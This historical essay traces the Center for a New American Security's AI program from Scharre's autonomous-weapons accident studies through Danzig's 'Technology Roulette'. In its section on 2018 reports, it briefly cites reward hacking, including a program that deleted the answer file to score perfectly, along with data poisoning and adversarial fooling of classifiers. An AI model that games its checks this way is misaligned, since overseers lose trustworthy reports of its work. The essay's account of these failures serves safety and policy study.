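# The growth of the Center for a New American Security's AI program, 2017 to 2025

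## The think tank and its early work on autonomous weapons

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that studies defense and foreign policy. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007. Since July 2017 it has run a named program on artificial intelligence (AI). The program first studied the use of AI by armed forces. Within several years it was also studying the risk that the most capable general-purpose AI models could cause or enable large-scale harm without military involvement. This expansion owed a good deal to how the institution works.

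CNAS describes itself as independent and bipartisan. It has closer ties to the Democratic Party than to the Republican Party. Flournoy left in 2009 to become under secretary of defense for policy, and the Obama administration hired several of her colleagues. But Richard Fontaine, the present chief executive, served on the National Security Council staff under George W. Bush and advised Senator John McCain. Some staff have returned to CNAS after serving in government. Flournoy returned as chief executive from 2014 to 2017. Robert Work ran CNAS in 2013 and 2014, became deputy secretary of defense, and was back at CNAS by 2018 as senior counselor for defense.

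CNAS is a small think tank, with 45 to 50 full-time employees and an operating budget of $13.6 million in fiscal year 2023, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Four of its seven research programs cover broad subjects such as defense or economics, and three cover regions of the world. AI belongs mainly to the Technology and National Security program. With so few staff, work on a subject as large as AI can depend on a handful of people.

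A think tank like CNAS can take up a new subject as a separately funded project. A foundation, company or government gives money for a stated purpose, and CNAS promises to spend it as the donor wishes. For any gift of $250 or more, CNAS also writes an acceptance letter reserving full control over the content. In principle, a donor can therefore choose the question but has no say in the answer, though choosing the question is already a significant influence. Resident staff write the papers and hold the briefings, joined by adjunct fellows, who are outside experts with looser ties to CNAS. *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* (Urwitz, 2017) names one such fellow, Gregory Allen, who had recently finished a major report on AI and international security. CNAS can also set up a panel of outside members to involve people who would never join the staff. At the press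 briefing in CNAS's *Transcript* (2018), Work presented an AI task force with a co-chair from Carnegie Mellon University and members including the founder of an AI company in Texas.

CNAS takes no institutional positions, and each publication carries only its authors' views. CNAS therefore has no official AI doctrine to track over time, and changes in its agenda appear only in the projects it starts, the people it assigns to them and what those people write.

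### The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons

CNAS's AI program grew out of earlier work on weapons, much of it by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to his biographies at Just Security and CNAS, he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013 and led the working group that drafted the Defense Department's first policy on autonomy in weapons. Robert Work described Scharre's role more modestly at the 2018 briefing, telling reporters that he "helped write" the policy.

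The Department of Defense set out the policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has activated it, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a person has selected. Its central rule was that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Three kinds of system could go through the ordinary approval process: semi-autonomous weapons; human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks and do not select humans as targets; and autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Anything else needed the consent of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before development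 and again before fielding.

Much of the text concerns accidents. The department wanted to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. It ordered realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, an analysis of unanticipated behavior, and new tests after every change to a system.

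Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) recognized the directive as the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The group, which wanted a ban, read it as a moratorium that senior officials could waive. It also doubted that testing could achieve what the department required, since realistic battlefield conditions are hard to recreate, especially with an adaptive enemy. Scharre raised a similar objection about testing after he left the government.

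### The accidents that worried Scharre

Scharre was publishing at CNAS by October 2014. The Ethical Autonomy Project there is a small example of how CNAS builds up a subject. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) began the project's series as a working paper, the format CNAS uses for preliminary findings. A primer on human control and another for delegates to the United Nations followed within two months. The project's long study of accidents, funded by the MacArthur Foundation, came out in February 2016, and in April Scharre and Sayler (2016) explained the subject again in a short brief. Most of CNAS's later work on AI risk drew on funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

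*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) set legal and moral questions aside. Scharre assumed a weapon that works properly and lawfully under most conditions, and asked how its risk differs from that of a similar weapon with a person in the loop.

In his main comparison, he supposes that four radar-hunting weapons share a flaw that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. It can hit one wrong object, but the operator can then stop firing. The Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it finds, which gives the flaw far more opportunity to cause harm. A hypothetical drone that must radio a person for approval of each strike carries about the same limited risk as the HARM. Without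 that approval step, the same drone, with several missiles and perhaps 8 to 24 hours in the air, could keep striking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

Scharre defined a system's damage potential as the harm it can do before someone corrects it. This grows with the hazard of the task, the delay before correction, the speed of attack, the ammunition on board and the range. It also grows with the number of copies in use, because identical weapons share software flaws. People make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Scharre therefore saw a new risk in autonomous weapons, "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of a military's own weapons attack its own forces.

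Scharre bases his view that careful testing would still leave such flaws behind on the theory of normal accidents, which he took from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that no designer has anticipated. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Accidents in a system with both properties may be rare, but they will happen over a long enough time. Perrow's standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. Then a pressure-release valve opened as it should but stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two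 hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one.

Scharre found the same pattern in the Patriot air defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 24 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The electronic identification that should have marked the plane as friendly failed. The operator trusted the machine and approved the shot, which killed the crew. On April 2 another battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was in automatic mode, and it fired. Its missile hit an American F-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why the missile had homed in on that plane.

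Those two shots made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, but the failure rate was tiny relative to the number of opportunities. The Army had deployed 60 batteries and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there were millions of possible encounters between them. If each encounter has an independent chance *p* of a wrongful shot, the chance of at least one such shot in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For illustration, if *p* is one in a million and *n* is two million, that chance is about 86 percent.

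The Patriot is slightly awkward evidence for keeping a person in the loop, since a person approved the first shot and set off the second. Scharre answered that people kept two accidents from becoming many because they could see that something was wrong and halt the system. He argued that a fully autonomous Patriot could well have repeated the Tornado error. He had some grounds for this counterfactual. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and a day after the Tornado's loss an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a battery that had locked on to his plane.

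In war, an enemy looks for flaws in a system, and people have less time to think. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged that a first strike of only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm. Stock exchanges can halt trading when automated orders drive prices down within minutes, as happened in the "flash crash" of May 2010, but Scharre pointed out that nobody can pause the fighting in a war.

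Scharre's February 2016 CNAS study of missiles and drones devoted only a few pages to neural networks, which learn from large sets of data and whose workings can be opaque even to their designers. He cited an experiment in which such networks identified images that look like static to a person as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. He mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could take in the broader context and adapt to novel situations, only in a footnote. He wrote that such systems "would introduce other potentially more serious challenges" and referred the reader to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

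### Two meanings of "AI safety"

In its older sense at CNAS, "AI safety" means the reliability of military AI, or whether AI that armed forces use works as intended and resists failure, deception and attack. One example of a failure is the Patriot air defense system that mistook a Tornado jet for a missile, where a targeting system misread its sensors and killed the wrong people. The remedies are better testing, better training and an operator who can stop the machine.

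Suppose that someone with little training in biology asks a general-purpose AI model for help in building a dangerous pathogen, and the model gives useful advice. The system has done what its user wanted, so it has not malfunctioned in the sense of the 2016 study. No military took part, and a human in the loop is no protection when that human is the source of the danger. Other safeguards are needed, for instance limits on what the model will answer or who may use it. This is one form of frontier-model catastrophe, which covers large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances.

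Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent collapse. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. Staff at a defense think tank can therefore work on catastrophic risk without taking a view on extinction.

Both camps use the phrase "loss of control," but its meaning varies. In the 2012 directive it mostly means that unauthorized parties, such as hackers, take over a weapon. Scharre used it for any case in which an autonomous system stops behaving as its operator intends, a definition broad enough to include simple malfunctions. In debates about frontier models it means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. From here on, the phrase has this stronger meaning. Scharre's runaway drone comes close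 to it for a few hours, until it runs out of ammunition or fuel.

Two policy tools also divide roughly along the same line. Confidence-building measures, such as notification, information sharing or agreed rules, lower the chance of war by misunderstanding. One example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, though Scharre noted that in 1983 the Soviets could have used it to ask about the missiles and would have learned nothing from an American denial. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling the specialized chips and data centers it needs. It would not have helped the Tornado's crew, but it suits frontier models, whose training takes a great deal of computing power.

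### The projects in order

CNAS's later AI projects overlap in time:

- July 25, 2017: the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative (the Initiative)
- 2017 to 2018: Richard Danzig's project on losing control of technology
- March 15, 2018, to 2023: the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (the Task Force), part of the Initiative
- August 2022: the AI Safety and Stability project (the Safety and Stability project)
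- 2025: AI Security and Stability, the new name of the Safety and Stability project

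## The 2017 initiative and its research agenda

CNAS launched the Initiative on July 25, 2017, with Paul Scharre in charge. A week earlier, in the podcast episode *How Artificial Intelligence Could Impact Warfare* (2017), CNAS had introduced him as the new director of its Technology and National Security program.

In the announcement, Urwitz described a project on how AI would change conflict and the global distribution of power. He named only one other participant, Gregory Allen. CNAS promised articles, reports and briefings, and an all-day conference in the autumn. Urwitz wrote nothing about safety or accidents, although Scharre had published a long study of accidents the year before.

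By the time the conference took place in Washington on November 1, safety was on the program. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017), CNAS's record of the day, lists a session called "AI Safety and Cybersecurity," one on how people and machines work together, and one on policy. Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, and Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, spoke in the safety session. Jack Clark, OpenAI's director of strategy and communications, spoke on policy. Other speakers came from the Army Research Laboratory and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Four companies sponsored the event, including SparkCognition, an AI firm whose founder sat on the safety panel.

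Eric Schmidt gave the main keynote as a conversation with Scharre. Schmidt was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a Pentagon advisory board on innovation. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he talked mostly about China's plan to dominate AI by 2030 and how slowly the Pentagon buys software. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, asked him whether a vision system that replaced thousands of soldiers on watch could become a single point of failure. She said soldiers would presumably speak up if something looked wrong. Scharre had made much the same point about identical weapons that share a flaw. Schmidt thought these were straightforward engineering problems.

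Another questioner cited Elon Musk's warnings about AI and asked about a contest between superintelligent systems. Schmidt dismissed this as a question for "the movie department," saying that nobody was building such systems or would in the next few years. He was a guest speaking for himself, so his answer doesn't show what CNAS staff believed. Scharre's own question to him, whether the United States should keep some components of AI from spreading to other countries, is better evidence of their thinking. Schmidt doubted that this would work, because the field moved quickly and had nothing like fissile material that a government could restrict. Compute governance depends on the opposite view, that governments can restrict advanced chips in that way.

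### Thirty entries under five headings

CNAS set out what it wanted to learn in the *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda*, an undated document with thirty entries, many with several questions. In the introduction, CNAS warned that existing AI was vulnerable to false data and had "control problems," and that an arms race in which nations and other actors ignored safety would harm everyone.

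Seven entries concern shifting power. CNAS asked which states, companies, militant groups and individuals would gain from AI, how fast the technology would spread, and which resources would become more valuable. It gave large sets of training data as an example and did not mention chips. It also asked how to measure progress in AI and which milestones would show that a change of approach was needed.

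The character of conflict has eight entries, the most of any topic. They cover how armed forces would fight, organize and recruit, the speed and lethality of combat, and whether the law of war would need to change. One concerns whether AI could alter the nature of war, which military theorists usually take to be constant while weapons and tactics change.

Four entries in the agenda concern crisis stability, the degree to which a crisis leaves neither side with a reason to attack first. If AI led a country to believe that it could destroy an enemy's forces in a single strike, both sides would have a reason to attack early. AI could also make attack easier relative to defense, or make it harder for leaders to keep a small war small. CNAS asked about these possibilities, and about applications of AI so risky that they might undermine stability by themselves.

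CNAS devoted five entries in its research agenda to prospects for cooperation. It asked what would lead countries and companies to cooperate or compete, what would happen if AI researchers published less openly, and how governments might react to sudden shocks, including accidents. It also asked which harms a country could avoid on its own and which it could avoid only by working with others.

### What the safety questions covered

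The remaining six entries are listed under "AI Safety." CNAS started from concerns about safety and control that AI researchers had already raised, and asked how they apply to national security and whether malware, cyber defenses and military robots would lessen or increase them.

CNAS next asked how vulnerable AI systems were to manipulation by competitors. An adversary can show an image classifier a picture made to fool it, or poison a system's data by corrupting the examples it learns from. CNAS then asked how the various actors who use AI for security would approach safety, and whether some had stronger reasons than others to take it seriously.

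The best-known question concerns a "race to the bottom" in safety for security applications. Two rival militaries developing similar systems may each prefer to test thoroughly, but if one suspects that the other will skip the tests to field its system first, it has a reason to skip them too. Both can then end up with less reliable weapons than they would have chosen if they had trusted each other. CNAS asked how likely such a race was and how far safety requires cooperation. In the last two entries, it asked how governments can prevent the misuse of AI technologies and how geopolitics and culture affect the desire for safety.

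This list is evidence against the claim that CNAS took up safety later. The agenda is undated, so the heading alone cannot prove that the program covered safety at launch, but the summit session shows that it did within about three months.

The heading's meaning is less clear. The question about misuse covers the earlier example of a person who makes a pathogen with a general-purpose model's help, since CNAS did not limit who misuses the technology or what kind of AI is involved. The questions about the desire for safety and how far safety requires cooperation could both cover a company that rushes out a frontier model. The entry on shocks includes accidents without restricting them to military ones, so it would cover a disaster caused by a commercial product. The entry on manipulation fits part of the pathogen case if the developer had trained the model to refuse and the user tricked it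 into answering.

The other safety questions, namely the opening one and those on actors' incentives and a race to the bottom, could not be read so broadly because CNAS explicitly tied them to security uses. The agenda almost entirely omitted loss of control over a civilian model. CNAS did not ask how such a model might come to resist correction, how its developer would notice, or what tests it should pass before release. The agenda could address an accident of this kind only after it happened, as a shock to which governments must react.

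The question about misuse is so broad that it is weak evidence that anyone at CNAS was thinking about pandemics. On the Initiative's later home page, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, CNAS described the subject as "the security dimensions of AI safety," which fits most of the six entries well. Safety was a topic almost from the beginning, but it mostly meant the reliability of military AI and the security of cyber systems. Sustained work on catastrophic risks from frontier models came later. The Initiative's early publications follow this pattern, with one partial exception.

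### China's military and the reading list

People at the Initiative published seven articles and reports between September and November 2017, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Reading List*. Six concerned who would lead in AI, and most of those were about China. In the seventh, Allen called for congressional hearings on weaponized AI.

In the longest paper, *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) used openly available Chinese-language documents to work out how officers in the People's Liberation Army thought about AI. They expected a shift from today's warfare, which depends on information networks, to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would be critical to military power. Their plans included AI support for commanders' decisions and swarms of drones to overwhelm the defenses of American aircraft carriers. A national policy of fusing military and civilian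 development could give the army access to the work of private companies.

The Chinese thinkers whom Kania cited used "singularity" to mean a battlefield on which people can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. This is narrower than the word's usual meaning in writing about superintelligence, the point at which AI begins to improve beyond human understanding. Kania judged that the Chinese military might be less reluctant than others to take people out of the loop. Most of Kania's proposals for the United States concerned competition, including research funding, talent, and limits on illicit technology transfer. Kania also urged Washington to explore ways to reduce the risks an arms race would pose to strategic stability.

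CNAS's reading list includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and five colleagues, and a newspaper article on AI's existential threat by Amodei and Ilya Sutskever. Among CNAS's own listed work, the closest in subject is a July 2017 podcast episode in which Scharre and Urwitz discussed Musk's dispute with Mark Zuckerberg over the future of AI.

### The report on malicious uses

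The partial exception is a joint report of February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. Scharre and Allen were among its 26 authors. The two lead authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Others came from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the security company Endgame and several universities. Another author, Helen Toner, worked at Open Philanthropy. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, paid for part of the work.

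The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, five months before CNAS began the Initiative, its first named AI program. Attendees included Scharre, who would become the Initiative's director; Amodei and Toner; Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, who worked on AI safety at the AI company DeepMind; and Stuart Armstrong and Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute.

That contact continued in November, when four people from the workshop, Amodei, Clark, Bryson and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, spoke at the CNAS summit. Scharre may have met some of them there, though he could well have known Crootof's work already, since she had written about autonomous weapons. In the month the report came out, Scharre interviewed Toner and Clark for the CNAS podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence's Transformative Effects on Society* (2018). In September 2018, he and Michael Horowitz,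 who also wrote for the Initiative, were guests on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018). The institute was worried about human extinction and the two guests analyzed military AI, but they shared an interest in accidents with nuclear weapons.

Brundage and colleagues looked about five years ahead in the report and divided the threats into three kinds. Digital attacks included hacking and fraudulent emails that AI tailors to each victim. Physical attacks included using drones as weapons, and political attacks included propaganda and surveillance. In each case, AI could do work that had required skilled people, so more attackers could strike more targets at lower cost. Their proposed remedies included assessing the risks of sensitive research before publication and giving users access to a powerful system through a central provider instead of releasing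 it to everyone.

Brundage and colleagues devoted their whole report to misuse, which is one entry in CNAS's own agenda. They deliberately left out two of the dangers that most concerned CNAS, a race to the bottom on safety and wars that escalate because of ever-faster autonomous weapons. They called such threats real and urgent but beyond their scope.

They came closest to discussing catastrophe from frontier models in the conclusion. They wrote that a highly capable system that takes little expertise to use might have a "just add your own goals" property, so people could direct it to do damage of an unprecedented kind and scale. They argued that preparation should start before such systems existed. An appendix describes an early form of compute governance discussed at the workshop. Manufacturers might build AI chips that prevent anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting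 the original, which would make it possible to limit the number of dangerous systems.

These passages are good evidence that Scharre and Allen had put their names to a warning about powerful general systems by early 2018, but they don't reliably indicate CNAS's priorities. Other people organized the workshop and led the drafting, and the report lists its authors in order of contribution, with Scharre eighth and Allen thirteenth.

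### The introductory reports of 2018

CNAS staff and fellows wrote three introductory reports for policymakers that summer. The first, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Scharre and Horowitz, appeared on June 19 with a preface by Robert Work that linked the report to the new Task Force. Much of its long section on safety comes from research on civilian AI.

One problem they explained is reward hacking, in which a system meets its goal as stated but in a way its designers did not intend. A program meant to win a boat race scored more points by circling through targets that kept reappearing, and never finished the course. Another program deleted the file of correct answers used to check its work and received a perfect score. They took the related problem of side effects from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, along with its example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody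 told it not to.

Scharre and Horowitz then gave examples of these problems in national security. A system that defends a network against malware might learn that people are a major source of infection and lock them out. It might also take a computer offline to keep new malware out. They warned that an enemy could disguise a tank so that an image classifier would identify it as a school bus. They did not expect such flaws to stop anyone from using AI, since governments and companies had kept using computers despite serious hacks.

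Reward hacking can also occur outside military settings, and researchers who worry about loss of control start from the same kind of failure. Scharre and Horowitz used the concept to explain why a security tool might be unreliable. They focused on this partly because they regarded AI with broad abilities as hypothetical. In *Highlighting Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with a military journal, Scharre (2017) said that current systems had unsolved safety problems. He added that a general-purpose ability to learn did not yet exist but would raise "significant long-term safety questions."

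The second report, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, came out on July 10, 2018. Horowitz, Scharre, Allen and three colleagues surveyed uses of AI, from cyberattacks to diplomacy, and its indirect effects. They expected AI to give small groups, and even individuals, hacking abilities that normally required a large company or a state. Their worst scenarios were mass unemployment, political unrest, forged evidence that nobody can tell from real evidence, and new forms of authoritarian rule. They did not include a scenario in which a civilian model causes or enables mass death.

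Kania joined Horowitz, Allen and Scharre to write *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, which CNAS published on July 25, 2018, exactly a year after the launch. They listed computing power, data and talent among six possible elements of national strength in AI. They noted that training the most advanced systems took a great deal of hardware, but that a trained system could then spread as easily as other software. They treated hardware as a source of national advantage and recommended limits on the export of sensitive technologies to protect that advantage.

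They also broadened the idea of a race to the bottom, which the research agenda had applied to security applications. They wrote that companies as well as countries might neglect safety in order to be first, and that accidents could follow "both in the commercial and military sectors." This is the clearest sign in the three reports that the Initiative's worry about competition could extend to civilian AI, but they made the point only once and did not indicate how large a commercial accident might be. The four recommended that the government spend more on safety research so that AI would be robust, reliable and explainable "in national security settings."

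## Richard Danzig's project on losing control of technology, 2017 to 2018

A month after launching the Initiative, CNAS received money for a separate project on how governments lose control of the technologies they build. Richard Danzig alone did the writing and speaking. He was secretary of the Navy from November 1998 to January 2001, advised Barack Obama's first presidential campaign on national security, and later worked mostly as a consultant to the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department.

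Danzig was already on CNAS's board when he succeeded William Perry, a former secretary of defense, as chairman, according to Inside Defense. CNAS (2009) named him as chairman that June, and Kurt Campbell held the post by February 2020 (CNAS, 2020). CNAS's biography of Danzig lists him as an adjunct senior fellow, the same loose tie that Gregory Allen had to CNAS in 2017.

Danzig had also written about a similar problem in a 2014 CNAS report on America's dependence on insecure computer systems, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*. According to Just Security, he complained at the launch that technologists don't know how people will use their inventions and that policymakers don't see how much those inventions have changed. He wanted Washington to talk with Russia and China about the danger that weak computer security poses to nuclear command and warning systems, Air & Space Forces Magazine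 reported. In 2018 he made a similar proposal about a wider range of technologies.

### Two grants from Open Philanthropy

In August 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $260,000 grant to CNAS for Danzig's work. He was to revise and publish a draft manuscript, host a workshop, and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The manuscript dealt with risks from advanced technology, and Open Philanthropy gave biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI as examples.

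Open Philanthropy funded the project mainly because it broadly agreed with Danzig. It shared his view that national security officials should think more about accidents and emergent risks (dangers that arise from the way complicated systems interact) and about how to respond to them. It also thought his experience made him a particularly good person to tell them so. Donors have no say in the conclusions of CNAS's authors, but Open Philanthropy had a fair idea of Danzig's before it paid, because the draft existed and it knew his opinions. The grant mostly paid for finishing the draft and bringing it to an audience.

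Open Philanthropy counted the grant as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, described the grant's purpose more directly in its own entry, as outreach on "catastrophic risks." CNAS therefore had funding for work on catastrophic risks within weeks of the Initiative's launch, although under a different heading and author.

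In September 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended another $400,352 to renew and expand the project. By then Danzig had published his report, and he planned to keep presenting its ideas to American officials and take them to national security leaders abroad. The two grants totaled $660,352, a large sum for one author's outreach at a think tank whose yearly budget was in the low tens of millions at most.

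### Why superiority does not bring security

CNAS published the report, *Technology Roulette* (Danzig, 2018), on May 30, 2018. Danzig began with the American military's policy of seeking better technology than any possible adversary, which he did not oppose. The military pursues superiority largely because it expects superiority to deter attack. But deterrence works only on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent a laboratory from leaking a pathogen or a program from misreading its data. Danzig expected complex, opaque, new and interconnected technologies to produce accidents, unplanned effects and openings for sabotage. He predicted that the United States would lose control of some of what it created. He used "loss of control" for all of these failures, so the term covered much more than AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop.

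Superiority could even make the danger worse. Other countries usually copy a new technology soon after it appears, and Danzig thought many of them would spend less on safety than the United States does. Each new owner also adds to the number of systems that can affect one another, so risk can grow faster than the number of owners. As an illustration, if *n* armed forces each field one such system, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might interact badly, which is 10 pairs for five forces and 45 for ten.

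This part of the argument depends on how quickly others catch up, because a country that kept a technology to itself would have only its own accidents to worry about. Danzig told Breaking Defense in an interview for *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) that the United States could not count on keeping a monopoly, and the article cited the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft as precedents. Rivals might have built the same things anyway, in which case American progress did not cause the added risk. This objection would weaken Danzig's case against relying on superiority, but not his case for preparing for accidents, since preparation would be needed whoever had built the technology first.

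Danzig also thought that nobody could estimate these risks reliably or eliminate them. This makes it hard for officials to decide how much speed or performance to give up for safety. His recommendations partly avoid this problem because he asked the military to prepare for failure without asking it to stop competing.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

In his 2016 study of autonomous weapons, Scharre had argued that a person in the loop limits the damage a faulty weapon can do. But Danzig thought this benefit was small and shrinking.

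As Breaking Defense explained Danzig's reasoning, human operators depend on computers for their information. Missile defenders see only a picture that computers have assembled from radar, satellites and other sensors, so an operator who approves a shot based on that picture is not an independent check on it. Similarly, if a program blames Russia for a cyberattack that came from North Korea, a person may still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering the wrong country.

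Danzig's historical example was the outbreak of the First World War. The German army had planned its mobilization in such detail that when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him it was impossible. Although he had full authority, he had no usable alternative. Breaking Defense added the crash of Air France flight 447, in which a minor sensor fault made the autopilot return control to the crew. A junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

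The article also used the Patriot shootings of 2003, which Scharre had offered as evidence for keeping people involved. The same cases can support both men because each had a different job in mind for the operator. The Tornado's crew died although a person had approved the shot, which fits Danzig's doubts about approval. Scharre put more weight on the operator's ability to notice an error and halt the system before it fired again. Stanislav Petrov's case is evidence against the strongest version of Danzig's view. In 1983 he depended on a machine for his picture of the attack, but he rejected that picture because it didn't match his own idea of a first strike. Such outside knowledge helps less when a system works too fast for anyone to reflect, or when its errors look plausible.

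### Preparing for accidents, including other countries'

Danzig made five recommendations. Within the United States, he wanted the military to shift some of its planning effort from hostile acts to accidents. He also wanted designers to think about how a system would fail and how its users would recover, because adding safeguards after people depend on a technology is very expensive and perhaps impossible. He cited insecure computer networks as a cautionary example.

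In the interview, Danzig said designers can build in an off switch. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to attack Iran's nuclear program, was set to shut down after a certain time, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was looking for similar switches for altered genes. Danzig also recommended more use of red teams, groups of outsiders who look for flaws that a project's own staff have missed.

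Danzig reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny used as director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Before starting a program, while they could still change its design or decide against it, managers had to estimate how long a rival power, or a terrorist group with the resources of al Qaeda in the 2000s, would need to turn the technology into a weapon. They also had to consider whether they would regret having developed it if someone stole it, whether foreign intelligence services might misread its purpose, and whether defenses could come first. The same questions would suit a developer about to release a frontier model.

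Danzig said his most demanding recommendation was to help America's opponents control their own technology. He reasoned that "pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses, and radiation" released by accident in one country could harm others. An advantage over that country would not protect the United States. He therefore wanted agreed ways to report accidents, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties. Several of these are confidence-building measures that would also limit the harm from accidents. A hotline lowers the chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, while a joint plan for an outbreak would also help contain the outbreak.

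Danzig's model was nuclear arms control. He told Breaking Defense that slow negotiation and imperfect inspection had still made the world safer, and that there were nine nuclear powers instead of the dozens many experts had expected in the 1960s. But he also said nuclear weapons had been easier to contain than AI or gene editing, because a bomb cannot copy itself or change its own controlling code. This difference weakens the comparison, at least for controls on who may have the technology. Governments could still report accidents if the technology spread, but they would have to be willing to admit them.

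*Cypherpunks: The Vast Conflict* (2018), a blog post by a computer security specialist, was an early criticism of this weakness. It praised Danzig as a policy thinker and agreed with him about the human in the loop, but argued that governments can no longer slow technology down. A selfie drone is almost the same machine as a military one, and governments buy too small a share of such products to dictate their design. Danzig had not asked for a general slowdown, so the objection does not apply to much of his program, but it does challenge his hope for shared controls. It also applies with some force to frontier models, because private companies build them and Danzig wrote mainly for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

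### AI as one danger among several

Danzig's summary of the report treats AI as one of several technologies that pose risks. He names it alongside synthetic biology and autonomous systems as a technology that governments were trying to control, and alongside pathogens, computer viruses and radiation as something that might escape by accident. He draws lessons from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks. The blog's author, who had read the full report, listed six threats in it, including AI, cyberwar, gene editing and nanotechnology. Biology and cyber together seem to matter at least as much to the argument as AI does.

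Breaking Defense gave a different impression. It put AI in its headline, and most of its scenarios were reliability failures in military AI, such as a program mistaking construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. Danzig came nearer to later worries about frontier models when he mentioned the accidental release of AI systems and compared bombs with technologies that can copy themselves. But his subtitle described his subject as what happens "as many militaries pursue technological superiority," and the developers he had in mind were mostly armed forces and their suppliers.

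### A thin link to the AI program

The Initiative certainly had contact with Danzig's project. Scharre hosted the report's launch on June 4, 2018, with a panel that included officials from IARPA and DARPA, according to CNAS's page for the event. Danzig's biography lists two other items with Scharre, a session on the ethics of AI research and one called "What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" Both men had also commented on drafts of a CNAS report on digital warfare. They knew each other's work, and anyone at the Initiative could easily have found Danzig's ideas.

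It is harder to find a change that those ideas caused. Scharre's study of accidents and the Initiative's summit session on AI safety both came before Danzig's report, so he could have reinforced the program's interest in accidents but did not start it.

Scharre's later writing overlaps with Danzig's in places but draws on other sources. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) warned that rival militaries might rush unsafe AI into service, and it too recommended cooperation with competitors. Scharre adapted parts of the article from his doctoral thesis, and its main text discusses several scholars of arms races but does not mention Danzig. He was also more hopeful than Danzig, who expected serious failures even from careful institutions. Scharre thought that militaries might manage AI safety more or less adequately if they were not under competitive pressure. *Catalyzing Crisis*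 (2024), a CNAS report on AI and catastrophe published six years after Danzig's, began its summary with the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022. That opening is weak evidence about influence, but it suggests that the report was meant as a response to new models rather than a continuation of Danzig's project.

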